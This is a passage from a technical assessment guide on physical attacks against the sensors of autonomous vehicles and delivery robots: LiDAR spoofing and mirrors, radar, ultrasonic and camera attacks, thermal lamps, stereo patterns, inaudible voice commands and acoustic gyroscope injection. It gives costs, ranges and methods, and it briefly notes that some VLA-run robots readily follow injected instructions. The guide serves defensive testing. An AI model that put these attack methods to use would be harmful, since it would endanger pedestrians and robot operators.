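| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 32% |

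A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time. The Horizon result is serious because the attack hid the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until it was too late to stop, and speed made little difference.

The AT128 result is weaker. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop below 40 metres mainly to their light sensor, which often missed the LiDAR's beam, and expect a better receiver to fix it. But at 20 to 30 metres the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time even without an attack, so the 50% figure is little evidence of the attack's effect there. The test clearly shows that the attack can remove a pedestrian at long range despite fingerprinting, but does not clearly show removal down to the braking distance.

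No driving software controlled the car in those runs. In a separate test, the team attacked a small vehicle that ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, and used an older LiDAR, the VLP-32c. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car. Under the ordinary removal attack, it drove into the inflatable car at no more than 5 km/h. At 15 km/h, it stopped for a fake wall that the team had injected. The team thus demonstrated high speed and complete loss of control, but in separate experiments.

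The threat is narrower still because the attacker needs a clear line of sight, a laser of the right wavelength, and a straight, flat road. The spoofer could turn only sideways, so it stood at the same height as the LiDAR, and it tracked only one LiDAR at a time. Its components cost about $2,300. The team also used about $11,400 of laboratory equipment, but more than half of that was for a signal generator that a device costing a few hundred dollars could replace.

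A delivery robot is slow enough to track easily, but kerbs, parked cars and passers-by would often block the beam. If the robot takes half a second to react and then decelerates at 1.5 m/s², it can stop within 1.5 metres, so an attacker would have to keep an obstacle hidden until the robot was about that close. The road test is weak evidence about that range, because even the undisturbed detectors missed the pedestrian at least half the time within 10 metres. On the car industry's points scale, repeating the attack on this robot would roughly score 4 for time, 6 for expertise, 0 for knowledge, 4 for window of opportunity and 7 for equipment, for a total of 21, which is rated as low feasibility.

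### Mirrors

A mirror can produce similar effects without a laser or timing. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) placed flat mirrors where a vehicle's LiDAR beams would hit them. When a beam bounces off a mirror, hits an object and returns the same way, the LiDAR calculates the object's position as if the beam had travelled in a straight line. It records the object in the direction of the mirror, at the distance to the mirror plus the distance from the mirror to the object. With a mirror 6 metres away and a wall 4 metres from the mirror, a phantom wall appears 10 metres away, behind the mirror.

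Yahia and colleagues drove a car running Autoware towards a turn at 8 km/h, with about $60 worth of mirror tiles at the corner. The tiles reflected the LiDAR's beams onto nearby surfaces, including the car's own side. With two tiles the detector reported an unknown object, and with six it reported a vehicle at 74% confidence. The car stopped for this phantom. At one mirror angle the phantom appeared only within the last few metres and caused a hard stop, while at a steeper angle it appeared before the turn. They also describe rear-end collisions, but these happened only in simulation.

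Mirrors can also hide objects. A 60 by 40 centimetre mirror, placed in front of a traffic cone 4 metres from a stationary car, removed the cone from the point cloud at all four angles tested. The beams struck the ground instead, so the car's map marked the cone's position as free space. This is worse than a gap in the data, which software might treat as unknown. Robots that build maps as they move can also record phantom objects. Autoware's map combined the false points from several scans into one solid obstacle.

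Random timing and fingerprinting don't help against mirrors, because every false point comes from the LiDAR's own pulse. On the points scale, a mirror beside a known delivery route might score 3 for expertise and 1 for window of opportunity, a total of 4. That score makes the attack highly feasible, so for a pavement robot, testing against mirrors is more urgent than testing against tracking lasers.

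*MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) describes a software defence against the phantoms. Its filter detects large flat surfaces with points apparently behind them. If the surface is a mirror, those points can't be direct echoes, because a mirror is opaque, and they are weaker than normal because the light loses strength at both reflections. A mirror that reflects 80% of the light, for example, returns at most 64% of the normal echo. On nine recordings of Yahia's attack, the filter removed 96.3% of the phantom's points and kept 99.99% of the other points. It took 59 milliseconds per scan on an ordinary processor, which would fit within the delivery robot's 100-millisecond scan if the robot's computer were as fast. The filter does not address curved or moving mirrors, bad weather, or hidden objects, so the cone would stay invisible.

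### Rain

Rain weakens the LiDAR's echoes and turns the road itself into a poor mirror that reflects light away from the sensor. Capraru and colleagues model the strength of an echo from distance z as

P(z) = (ρ/z²) · exp(−0.02 · R^0.6 · z),

where ρ is the surface's reflectivity and R the rainfall in millimetres an hour. In heavy rain of 30 millimetres an hour, an echo from ten metres keeps about 21% of its dry-weather strength. On a wet road in heavy rain, the number of ground points beyond 12 metres fell by more than 90%.

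A common check for false objects relies on the empty "shadow" that a real car leaves in the LiDAR data by blocking the view of the road behind it. An injected car leaves no shadow because the road behind it is still visible. On a wet road, the LiDAR detects few ground points behind either car, which makes them hard to tell apart, and such checks failed at distances of about 10 metres or more.

Capraru's team also argues that rain lets attackers succeed with fewer points, about 10 to 20 in carefully chosen positions. Their simulations only partly support this. At 10 to 20 metres the attack used 20 points even in clear weather, so the saving there seems to come from the choice of positions. The number fell to as few as 2 only at 20 to 24 metres, and in the heaviest rain a simulated VLP-16 then reported the false car just 20% of the time. The attack assumes precise placement, which random timing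 prevents. Rain also shortens the distance at which an attacker can pick up the LiDAR's beam, though in the model it remains at least 6 metres. The lesson for assessors is to repeat any shadow-based test on wet ground.

### Radar and frequency-modulated LiDAR

Car radars usually transmit continuously while sweeping their frequency upwards in a ramp, called a chirp. By the time an echo returns, the radar is transmitting at a higher frequency, and it calculates the distance from the difference between the two frequencies. For a ramp that rises at S hertz per second, the difference is f = S · 2d/c, where d is the distance and c is the speed of light. If a radar sweeps 300 MHz in one millisecond, the echo from a bin ten metres away differs by 20 kHz. A false echo that arrives 100 nanoseconds later differs by 50 kHz, so the bin appears to be 25 metres away. Movement also shifts the frequency,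 so radars compare ramps of different slopes to separate distance from speed.

To place a false object, an attacker must therefore match the radar's frequency band, the slope of its ramp and the ramp's start time. Yan, Xu and Liu tried this in *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) on a stationary Tesla Model S, with professional signal equipment on a cart 2 to 3 metres in front of it. Spoofing only partly worked. The radar transmitted in short bursts with long pauses, which made precise injection unlikely, but the distance on the car's display changed periodically as the team varied the slope of its signal. Jamming was much easier. The car displayed the cart as another vehicle, which vanished from the display as soon as the team turned the jammer on and returned when they turned it off.

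By the same reasoning as for LiDAR, unpredictably changing the slope or start of a radar's ramps should make false objects jump about or disappear. This would not stop a jammer that covers the whole band. The Tesla tests are ten years old and involved one radar at very short range, so they show that such attacks are possible but not how vulnerable a current vehicle is.

Some newer LiDARs measure distance by sweeping the frequency of their light instead of sending separate pulses. Sato's teams tested none of these. An isolated false pulse does not imitate a sweep, so an assessor whose robot uses one of these LiDARs needs to test it directly rather than rely on the teams' results.

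### Ultrasonic sensors

Ultrasonic sensors calculate distance with the same formula as LiDAR, but use the speed of sound, about 340 metres a second. An obstacle 2 metres away returns an echo after about 12 milliseconds, and a timing error of one millisecond changes the measured distance by only 17 centimetres. An attacker's electronics can therefore be about a million times slower than those needed to attack LiDAR.

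The ultrasonic sensor reports only the first echo, so a false one must arrive between the end of the outgoing pulse and the true echo. Yan and colleagues note that cars vary the interval between pulses, which makes this window hard to predict. They therefore sent a false pulse every few milliseconds, much as high-frequency removal gets round random timing in a LiDAR. The car then displayed obstacles where none existed, but the distances usually jumped at random, so the varied timing limited the attackers' control over the reading but did not prevent false alarms.

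Jamming had more dangerous results. Of eight standalone sensors, some responded to continuous ultrasound by reporting an obstacle at zero distance, and others reported no obstacle. The first kind compares the sound with a fixed threshold, so the noise registers as a loud echo. The second raises its threshold as the surroundings get louder, until the true echo falls below it. Cars from Audi, Volkswagen, Tesla and Ford all behaved like the second kind and gave no warning of a real obstacle. A self-parking Tesla drove into obstacles while the jammer ran. The jammer worked from 10 metres against the Tesla's parking display, but only from 1 metre or less during self-parking. Sound-absorbing foam could also hide an object without a transmitter.

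### What to measure and what failure looks like

An assessor can begin by measuring the LiDAR's firing intervals with a light sensor and an oscilloscope, since datasheets omit them. Every 100 nanoseconds of unpredictable variation in these intervals adds 15 metres of uncertainty about where an attacker's false point will appear. Pulses that arrive in pairs with a changing gap suggest that the LiDAR uses fingerprinting.

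The assessor next records scans of the same scene with and without interference, on closed ground and with eye protection. A team without a suitable laser can first alter recorded scans, moving the points in one sector to random distances along their beams. The assessor then measures the share of an object's points that disappear, the width of the affected sector, and how many consecutive scans the object stays hidden for. In the road test, the attack apparently had to remove at least 95% of a pedestrian's points to fool the detector completely. The assessor also needs the detection rate without an attack at every distance, to avoid counting ordinary misses as successful attacks.

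| Attack | What appears in the data |
|---|---|
| Injected object | a cluster that shifts between scans, often with ground visible behind it |
| Injection against random timing | points stretched along the beams |
| High-frequency removal | a missing object and random speckle across a sector |
| Mirror phantom | a solid, rather dim object behind a flat surface |
| Object hidden by a mirror | smooth, apparently free ground |
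| Radar jamming | a tracked object that vanishes at once |
| Ultrasonic jamming | a reading fixed at zero or at the maximum |
| Ultrasonic spoofing | distances that jump or oscillate |

The speckle left by high-frequency removal rarely occurs naturally, so software can look for it even when the object is missing from the LiDAR data. The delivery robot's test measures how far away a hidden obstacle reappears. The robot fails if that distance is less than the 1.5 metres it needs to stop and neither speckle detection nor another sensor has already slowed it down.

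## Assessing cameras and microphones

An attacker can use light, sound or radio waves to change a camera's picture at several stages between the lens and the robot's software. A countermeasure at one stage rarely stops an attack at another. Attacks that send a timed false echo don't work on cameras, because cameras don't emit a signal.

### From lens to picture

The lens focuses light onto an array of light-sensitive pixels, each of which collects charge for a set time, called the exposure. Pixels can't distinguish colours, so manufacturers cover them with a mosaic of tiny filters, usually in blocks of one red, one blue and two green. A readout circuit turns the charges into numbers, often one row at a time. The numbers travel along a cable to the image signal processor, which reconstructs full colour, reduces noise and adjusts brightness. Software then uses the brightness of the finished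 picture to set the next exposure.

*SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 42 security papers on this pipeline and rated the attacks using the car industry's standard.

| Stage | Attack | Range | Risk to a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens | sound moves a focusing lens | under 0.1 m | low |
| Lens | projected pattern enters as lens flare | under 1 m | medium |
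| Pixels | infrared light blinds the sensor | under 10 m | high |
| Row readout | flickering light draws stripes | under 0.5 m to under 10 m | four high, two medium, one low |
| Readout circuit | EMI alters the charge readings | under 1 m | medium |
| Cable | a device replaces the image data | under 0.1 m | low |

The low ratings depend partly on how hard it is to get within 10 centimetres of a car's camera, but anyone on the pavement can get that close to the camera on a parked delivery robot.

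### Too much light

A dazzling beam saturates the pixels it hits. The camera then shortens its exposure to compensate, which darkens the rest of the picture and can hide more of the scene. Strong light also reflects between lens surfaces and forms faint extra images. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023) combined lens flare and automatic exposure, projecting patterns into a camera to create false objects or alter real ones.

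Silicon pixels also respond to near-infrared light, which people can't see. A filter in front of the sensor can block it, and the invisible road-sign attack by Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues relies on cameras that lack one. The filter is a cheap fix for ordinary colour cameras, but it doesn't suit cameras that use infrared lamps at night or depth cameras that project infrared dots. It also doesn't stop attacks that use visible light.

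Merging several exposures helps more against dazzling, because a very short exposure may keep detail that a longer one loses. Kühr and colleagues demonstrated this on their test bench. Merging exposures also gives an attacker who can pulse the light a new way to attack the camera.

### Light that changes faster than the camera

Most CMOS sensors, the common type in cameras, expose their rows one after another, a method called a rolling shutter. Suppose a sensor has 1,000 rows and starts each one 20 microseconds after the last, so a full pass takes 20 milliseconds. A lamp that flickers 500 times a second goes through ten cycles in that time and leaves ten bright and ten dark bands in the image, each about 50 rows high, while people nearby see a steady light. The bands fade as the exposure gets longer, and they vanish when it lasts a whole number of flicker cycles, because every row then collects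 the same amount of light.

The bands usually drift. At 30 pictures a second, this lamp completes 16⅔ cycles per picture, so the pattern shifts by two-thirds of a cycle each time. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) therefore concentrates on removing the timing mismatch between lamp and shutter, so that coloured stripes stay still on a traffic sign. The light falls on the sign and need not enter the lens directly, but the attack still depends on the camera exposing its rows at different times, and a camera that exposes them all at once would record no stripes.

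One proposed defence reads the sensor's rows in random order. If an attack spoils a band of 50 rows, the damaged rows are scattered across the picture, about one in every 20, and software can fill them in from their neighbours. This would help less against the ten-cycle flicker above, which darkens half of all rows, because scattering them turns the stripes into heavy noise. The defence also requires a sensor whose row order can change, so a robot's owner usually can't add it later.

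### Pulsed light and merged exposures

Temporal high dynamic range (HDR) imaging merges several exposures taken in quick succession, and it assumes that the lighting stays the same throughout. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) violated that assumption with a pulsed lamp.

Suppose a camera takes exposures of 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds while a lamp flashes briefly every 10 milliseconds. The long exposure catches five flashes, the middle one at most one, and the short one usually none. The light added to exposure b is

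Q_b = E · ∫ p(t) dt,

where E is the lamp's strength at the camera, p(t) is its flash pattern on a scale from 0 to 1, and the integral runs over that exposure. The attack needs Q_b to differ enough between exposures. The attacker doesn't have to know when each one starts.

The result depends on the camera's merging software, which manufacturers keep secret. The picture probably turns dark when the software rejects the overexposed long exposure and relies on the short one, in which a night scene is almost black. Other cameras produced pictures that were too bright.

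The team tested seven cameras indoors in low light, with the lamp 2 metres away. It compared the pulses with a steady light and with randomly timed flashes to separate the effect of timing from that of brightness. The table gives the share of frames that were at least 80% darker under the pulses than under each comparison light.

| Camera | Compared with steady light | Compared with random flashes |
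|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ (no merging) | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| Three others | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are easy to misread because the table's measure would count even the undisturbed scene on the Wyze, a home security camera, as extremely dark. The camera's median brightness was 11.2 in that scene, 68.2 under steady light and 9.0 under the pulses. The pulses cancelled the brightening that the lamp should have caused and left the picture only slightly darker than normal. The camera still treated the scene as dark, switching on its spotlight or infrared lamp in all 10 trials with pulses and in none of the 20 with the other lights.

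The HQ camera's results also weaken the explanation, because this camera merged no exposures and 27% to 30% of its frames were still at least 50% darker than under the comparison lights. Pulsed light evidently disturbs automatic brightness control as well, although the most extreme darkening was rarer on the HQ camera than on the iPhone or the Wyze.

The attack mostly fails in daylight. In a simulation with the lamp 4 metres away, the strongest setting darkened a night picture by 80% but changed a daytime one by less than 4%. The effect also fell sharply beyond about 10 metres.

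Domeke and colleagues then tested a parked car running OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, with the lamp 3 metres in front of it. The part of the picture containing a traffic cone became at least 50% darker in 23% of frames, and its contrast with the background fell by up to 90.8%. A pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter, with glare around them. The display normally showed a green path, or a red one when an object blocked the way, but it showed neither under the pulses. The team did not observe what the driving software had detected, and the car never moved, so the test shows only that the pulses degraded the picture and removed the path from the display.

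As a defence, the team compared each exposure's brightness with its recent values and dropped any outlier before merging. In 756 simulated night cases, this check found the corrupted exposure every time and rejected no clean ones. The median brightness error fell from 60.5% to 12.6%. But every case had three exposures with only the longest corrupted, which is the easiest version of the problem. The prototype also took 109 milliseconds per picture, during which the delivery robot would travel 16 centimetres. It needs the separate exposures, which commercial cameras seldom provide. A buyer can avoid the weakness by choosing a sensor that captures bright and dark detail at the same moment.

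### Sound and radio interference

Some cameras steady their pictures with a gyroscope and a movable lens. Sound at the gyroscope's resonant frequency can trigger a false correction. Suppose a camera covers 60 degrees with 1,920 columns of pixels, or 32 per degree. A false rotation of 10 degrees a second during a 20-millisecond exposure smears the picture by about six pixels, enough to blur a distant pedestrian but not a bin two metres away. Sound can also move the focusing lens directly, but in the attacks Kühr and colleagues reviewed, this worked only from within 10 centimetres. A camera with a fixed lens and no stabiliser avoids both problems.

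Radio interference can corrupt an image after the sensor has captured the light, either while the pixel signals are still small voltages or while the digitized values travel along the cable. The readout-circuit attack in Kühr's review targeted a CCD, an older type of sensor, using custom equipment within a metre. For a robot with a modern sensor, the cable deserves attention first, because interference there has already removed lines from a robot arm's images. Shielding the cable and keeping it short reduce the interference it picks up, and a checksum on each image line lets the software detect data corrupted in transit.

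### Stereo depth

A stereo camera measures distance by finding the same point in its left and right pictures. The point's sideways shift between the two pictures, called the disparity d, gives its distance Z = f·B/d, where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the gap between the lenses. With a focal length of 600 pixels and lenses 10 centimetres apart, an object 5 metres away has a disparity of 12 pixels.

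To find the disparity, software tries many shifts and gives each a matching cost C. If a surface carries stripes that repeat every s pixels, the cost repeats too:

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + n·s) for any whole number n.

With stripes four pixels apart, shifts of 8 and 16 pixels match almost as well as the correct 12. Choosing 8 puts the object at 7.5 metres, and choosing 16 puts it at 3.75.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used this ambiguity to cause controlled errors. They tested two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, a system that combines stereo with LiDAR, and two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435. On the ZED2, simple repeating patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a real driving setup, a pattern shown for half a second triggered emergency braking. They ran their tests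 at up to 40 km/h in a simulator.

*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes a braking test in which the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of it seem closer than it was. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that the same error can happen without an attacker, for example at a striped fence. The test is therefore worthwhile even for an operator who considers an attack unlikely.

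Striped patterns do not always fool depth estimation. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that a plain repeated patch 7 metres away produced an estimate of 7.1 metres, so its attack optimises the intervals in the pattern instead. The two results are compatible, because repetition adds wrong candidate matches without removing the right one. *Illusion of Depth* traces the errors to how pixels sample a pattern and how calibration aligns the two images, so small differences between cameras may determine which match is chosen. Testing a robot with one striped board is therefore not enough to show that it resists these attacks.

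*DoubleStar* (2021) creates a false obstacle with two light sources. The matching software wrongly pairs the highlight from one with the highlight from the other, which produces a large disparity. On the example camera, a false disparity of 40 pixels would put an obstacle 1.5 metres away, the distance at which the delivery robot must begin to stop. The attacker can change the false distance by moving the lights.

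Stereo patterns have features of both an attack on the device and a change to the scene. The camera records both images accurately, as it would with a malicious sticker. But a depth camera outputs distances, and these are wrong before any object detector receives them. The error also depends on the camera's lens spacing, sampling and calibration. When choosing a defence, it makes sense to treat these patterns as a sensor attack, because the fix belongs in the step that matches the two images.

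Bhupathiraju and Ishizue's team found that existing defences failed in its tests, and proposed one that uses the similarity scores. An ordinary corner or edge has one clearly best match, while a repeating pattern has several that are nearly equal. The team's software detects repeating patterns from these near-ties and suppresses the wrong depth. Where it can't recover the correct depth, the robot should treat the area as unknown and slow down, because treating it as empty would help an attacker hide an obstacle.

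In principle, the robot's movement provides another check. In the example, the false distance of 7.5 metres is 1.5 times the true one. As the robot advances, the stripes and the disparity grow together, so that ratio stays the same. A stationary object therefore seems to approach at 2.25 metres a second, while the robot's wheel speed is only 1.5 metres a second. Software could flag the difference, although a moving object could also cause a mismatch, and a half-second pattern might end before the check had enough data.

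### Thermal cameras

Thermal cameras form images from the heat that objects radiate, which helps vehicles and drones detect people at night. In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) found three weaknesses in these cameras and exploited all three with a $20 ceramic heat lamp whose radiation people can't see.

One weakness lies in how the camera compresses its wide range of raw values into 256 levels of brightness. Normally it boosts contrast where most of the values lie. In a scene with very varied temperatures, this step can stop working, and the camera simply stretches everything between the coldest and hottest pixel:

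I_eq = α · (I − I_min)/(I_max − I_min) · 255.

For one of the cameras, α was 0.83. If the raw values run from 7,000 to 7,500, a pedestrian with a value of 7,400 has a brightness of 169. If a lamp raises the maximum to 12,000, the pedestrian's brightness falls to 17, and the person almost disappears. The lamp can be anywhere in view, because its position doesn't affect the maximum.

A lamp 2 metres from the camera cut a pedestrian's brightness by 91%, and one at 20 metres cut it by 50%. The team then drove towards a pedestrian at 40 km/h from 50 metres away. With images from the FLIR Boson, all three detection networks missed the person every time, but the team had set that camera's contrast limit in the outdoor tests to imitate a scene with widely varying temperatures. The networks missed the person 93% to 100% of the time with a second camera and 43% to 78% with a third. In a public driving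 dataset, between 19% and 32% of images would trigger the weakness, depending on the contrast limit.

Another attack leaves a mark in a thermal camera's image that persists after the lamp is gone. Thermal cameras recalibrate every few minutes by estimating a correction for each pixel. If a hot shape stays in view before recalibration, the camera overcorrects those pixels, and a dark copy of the shape remains there until the next calibration. At night, five seconds of exposure at half a metre was enough for one camera, while the Boson needed 60 seconds at 3 metres. On a car driving 500 metres at 40 km/h, the marks caused false pedestrian detections at rates of at least 55% to 92%, depending on the camera. An attacker could expose a delivery robot's camera in this way while the robot waits at a crossing or loading bay.

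The lens causes the third weakness. Heat reflected inside it forms a copy of the lamp, in the same shape, on the opposite side of the image's centre. A human-shaped source fooled the detectors in 61% to 100% of images when the camera stood still. When the camera moved at 2.5 km/h, the rate dropped to 76% for one detector and below 30% for the other two, so this attack is much less effective against a moving robot.

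Bhupathiraju and colleagues designed a countermeasure for each weakness:

| Weakness | Countermeasure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | ignore sharp spikes from very hot areas | pedestrian detected in 96.3% of images at 20 m and 100% at 10 m |
| Calibration | stop correcting a pixel whose correction keeps rising | mark removed; a person standing for five minutes stayed visible |
| Lens reflection | darken the point opposite any very hot area | all false copies suppressed |

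An attacker who knows about the filter might place a lamp exactly opposite a real pedestrian in the picture, so that the filter darkens the person. The published tests don't cover that case. The calibration defence may also have a gap. Its counter resets whenever the correction falls, so an attacker might be able to keep resetting it by moving the lamp in and out of view.

### How silent signals become speech

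A microphone's diaphragm responds to ultrasound as well as to audible sound. An attacker can vary the amplitude of an ultrasonic tone to match a recorded command m(t), which gives the signal (1 + m(t))·cos(ωt). People nearby don't hear speech because all of the signal's energy lies above 20 kHz.

The amplifier's slight nonlinearity recovers the command. Its squared term, with strength a₂, produces a low-frequency part that passes the microphone's filter:

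a₂ · (½ + m + ½m²).

The constant ½ carries no sound, m is the command, and ½m² is distortion. Software can check for the distortion, but an attacker can reduce it by making m smaller. If m peaks at 0.1, the distortion is only about 5% as strong as the command. A smaller m also weakens the command, so the attacker needs a louder source or a shorter distance.

A laser whose brightness varies with the command's audio signal produces the same result by heating the microphone, through the chain of conversions that Xiao and colleagues describe. The laser needs a clear line of sight to the microphone, but its light can pass through a window that would block most ultrasound.

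A filter before a microphone's amplifier helps against ultrasound but not against a laser, whose signal is already at speech frequencies. An opaque cover with a bent sound channel blocks the laser beam but lets voices through. Comparing two microphones a few centimetres apart can also expose a narrow beam, because it hits only one of them, while a real voice reaches both. A wider beam or a second laser might defeat that comparison.

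These attacks matter when a robot acts on speech without checking who spoke. The example delivery robot has no microphone, so they don't affect it. If its owner added voice control for opening the lid or telling the robot to wait, an assessor should first play the command through an ordinary loudspeaker. If the robot obeys, an attacker on an empty street doesn't need ultrasound, because its main advantage is that bystanders can't hear it. Requiring a code or a button press for any command that moves the robot or opens the lid protects against both audible and ultrasonic commands. This protection is especially important for robots run by VLA models, some of which follow injected instructions far more readily than others.

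### Signs to look for in the recordings

An assessor should record the same scene in daylight and at night, each time with no interference, with a steady light and with a changing light. The steady light shows how much of the damage comes from brightness alone. Raw exposures and both stereo images are worth saving if the camera provides them, because the finished image may hide the stage at which the error began. LED street lamps can cause bands in the image and sunlight can cause flare, so one odd frame proves little. A false shape that stays on the same pixels while the robot turns is better evidence of a fault inside the camera.

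| What appears | Likely cause | What the attack exploits |
|---|---|---|
| White glare with the rest of the picture too dark | dazzling light and exposure control | device |
| Faint shape opposite a bright or hot source | reflection inside the lens | device |
| Horizontal bands, drifting or fixed | flickering light and a rolling shutter | device |
| Frames that turn nearly black under added light | pulsed light and merged exposures or brightness control | device |
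| Blur in one direction while the robot stands still | sound at the stabiliser | device |
| Missing lines or pieces of different frames | EMI on the cable | device |
| Striped surface whose distance jumps in steps | repeating pattern in stereo matching | border |
| Thermal scene that fades when a hot object appears | loss of contrast correction | device |
| Dark thermal shape that stays on the same pixels | heat before calibration | device |
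| Clear, accurate picture with the wrong object label | sticker or printed patch | scene |

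## Assessing motion sensors and satellite positioning

The delivery robot tracks its movement with an IMU, which measures turning and acceleration, and a GNSS receiver, which gives its position to within a few metres. The IMU responds quickly but, unlike the receiver, accumulates errors. The main threat to the IMU is sound, while the main threat to the receiver is radio, because satellite signals are so faint that a small transmitter can drown them out or replace them.

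### Why sound moves a motion sensor

A micromachined accelerometer contains a tiny mass on springs. When the robot accelerates, the mass lags behind, and the sensor measures its displacement d electrically. If the mass is m and the springs have stiffness k, the acceleration is a = −k·d/m. A gyroscope has a similar mass, which it keeps vibrating along one axis at velocity v. When the robot turns at rate ω, the Coriolis effect pushes the mass sideways with an acceleration of −2ω × v, and the sensor calculates the turning rate from the sideways displacement.

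Sound is a series of pressure changes that push on the sensor's mass. Pushes at the mass's natural frequency add up, as they do on a playground swing, until the mass moves much as it would in a real turn or jolt. According to *Injected and Delivered* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2018), accelerometers typically resonate at several kilohertz, which people can hear, and gyroscopes above 19 kHz, which most adults can't.

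The sensor takes samples far too slowly to record such a vibration correctly. Suppose sound shakes the delivery robot's gyroscope at 20,003 Hz while it takes 1,000 samples a second. Aliasing leaves only the difference from the nearest multiple of the sampling rate:

20,003 − 20 × 1,000 = 3 Hz.

The robot now appears to swing left and right three times a second. A software filter can't remove this swing without also removing real turns of the same frequency. *Un-Rocking Drones* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes a drone system in which the digital low-pass filter comes after sampling, when the false signal is already low in frequency.

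### Why steady control is difficult

Software adds up the gyroscope's readings to calculate the robot's heading. A false 3 Hz swing that peaks at 5 degrees a second changes the heading by about half a degree before it reverses. A constant false reading of 5 degrees a second makes the heading error grow steadily, reaching 50 degrees after 10 seconds.

To produce a constant false reading, an attacker needs sound at an exact multiple of the sampling rate, here 20,000 Hz. But the sensor's clock drifts, and aliasing magnifies the drift. If the sampling rate changes by ΔF, the false signal's frequency changes by −n·ΔF, where n is the multiple. For example, if the rate rises from 1,000 to 1,000.1 samples a second, the twentieth multiple moves to 20,002 Hz. The attacker's 20,000 Hz tone then produces a reading that oscillates at 2 Hz, and the heading error stops growing. Tu's team tracked the matching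 frequency for one phone's gyroscope over three hours and found that it varied over a 10 Hz range.

### The founding experiments

In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015), Son, Shin and colleagues played single tones to 15 types of gyroscope from a speaker 10 centimetres away. Seven types resonated, and their readings fluctuated up to 31 times as much as in silence. The team then built two drones with different vulnerable gyroscopes and mounted a small speaker 10 centimetres from the sensor. One drone crashed in all 20 trials. Its software used the false readings without checking them, which made the motor commands jump between minimum and maximum. The other kept flying because sound affected only its measurement of horizontal rotation, which a magnetic compass also measured.

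The 37.58-metre range that Xu and colleagues give for acoustic attacks also comes from this experiment, but nobody tested the attack at that distance. Son's team found that the drone crashed at 108.5 decibels and calculated how far away a much louder source could be and still produce that level. Sound loses 20·log₁₀(d) decibels between one metre and d metres, so a loudspeaker that produces 140 decibels at one metre still delivers 108.5 at 37.58 metres. The same calculation gives a range of 17 centimetres for the speaker the team used.

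*WALNUT* (Trippel, Weisse and colleagues, 2017) tested whether attackers could control accelerometers rather than just disrupt them, using two samples of each of 20 models. In 15 models, the filter let through enough vibration for aliasing to produce a false signal. In 13, the amplifier clipped the vibration signal unevenly, which left a constant offset. Some models had both weaknesses.

Clipping gives an attacker longer control than aliasing because it doesn't depend on the sensor's clock. The team could shape a sensor's output indefinitely with clipping. With aliasing, it could do so for only one or two seconds on digital sensors, and for tens of seconds on analogue sensors with a steadier external clock. In one demonstration, a phone played a music file that shook its own accelerometer, and the false readings steered a toy car that the phone controlled.

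Tu and colleagues overcame the clock drift by watching how the device responded and adjusting the sound to match. One method makes the sound louder when the false reading goes in the desired direction and quieter when it doesn't. Another switches between two nearby tones just as the false reading would reverse, which keeps it going in the desired direction. If the false reading peaks at A, it can average up to A/π with the first method and 2A/π with the second. An average of 5 degrees a second requires a peak of about 16 degrees a second with the first method, or 8 with the second. In one test, a stationary phone recorded a turn of 1,008 degrees in about 25 seconds.

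The team could steer the readings of 17 of the 25 devices it tested. Two more responded only slightly, four malfunctioned, and two showed no effect. Of the two small self-balancing robots tested, one sped up in the direction the attacker chose, and the other stopped working and fell over.

Sound visibly affected the first robot from up to 7.8 metres away, but Tu and colleagues estimate that control works at only a third to a half of the maximum distance at which sound has any effect. The delivery robot passes through that range in about 5 seconds, and finding a suitable tone by hand usually took 10 to 60 seconds, so a bystander who doesn't walk alongside might disturb its gyroscope but probably couldn't steer it.

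### Recent results on drones, headsets and legged robots

Drones that follow people use a motorised mount, called a gimbal, to keep the camera steady. The gimbal relies on a gyroscope, so false readings make it turn the camera. In *Banshee*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) used sound to cause such readings and make a commercial drone follow the wrong person. A sudden camera turn shifts everyone in the picture, and the tracking software may then mistake someone nearby for its target. To keep the camera turning one way, the attack inverts the sound wave whenever the movement begins to reverse.

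In flight, the drone switched to the wrong person in 60% of trials and lost its target in another 20%. But the team had attached the sound source and an extra motion sensor to the gimbal. The only contactless tests were on a bench, with a speaker about 10 centimetres away producing about 110 decibels. The overall success rate of about 95% combines ten sets of bench trials with one set of flights, so it is weak evidence that someone on the ground could redirect a passing drone. In simulation, trackers designed to cope with camera movement were no safer. Doubling the frame rate to 60 frames a second helped, because the scene shifted less between frames.

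Controlling the drone's flight precisely is even harder. Gao and colleagues (2022) point out that sound aimed at one axis of a motion sensor also affects the others, so an attempt to turn a drone may make it roll or pitch and crash.

The weakness persists in newer consumer products. *Siren Song* (2025) reports successful acoustic attacks on the accelerometers that extended-reality headsets use to track the wearer's head.

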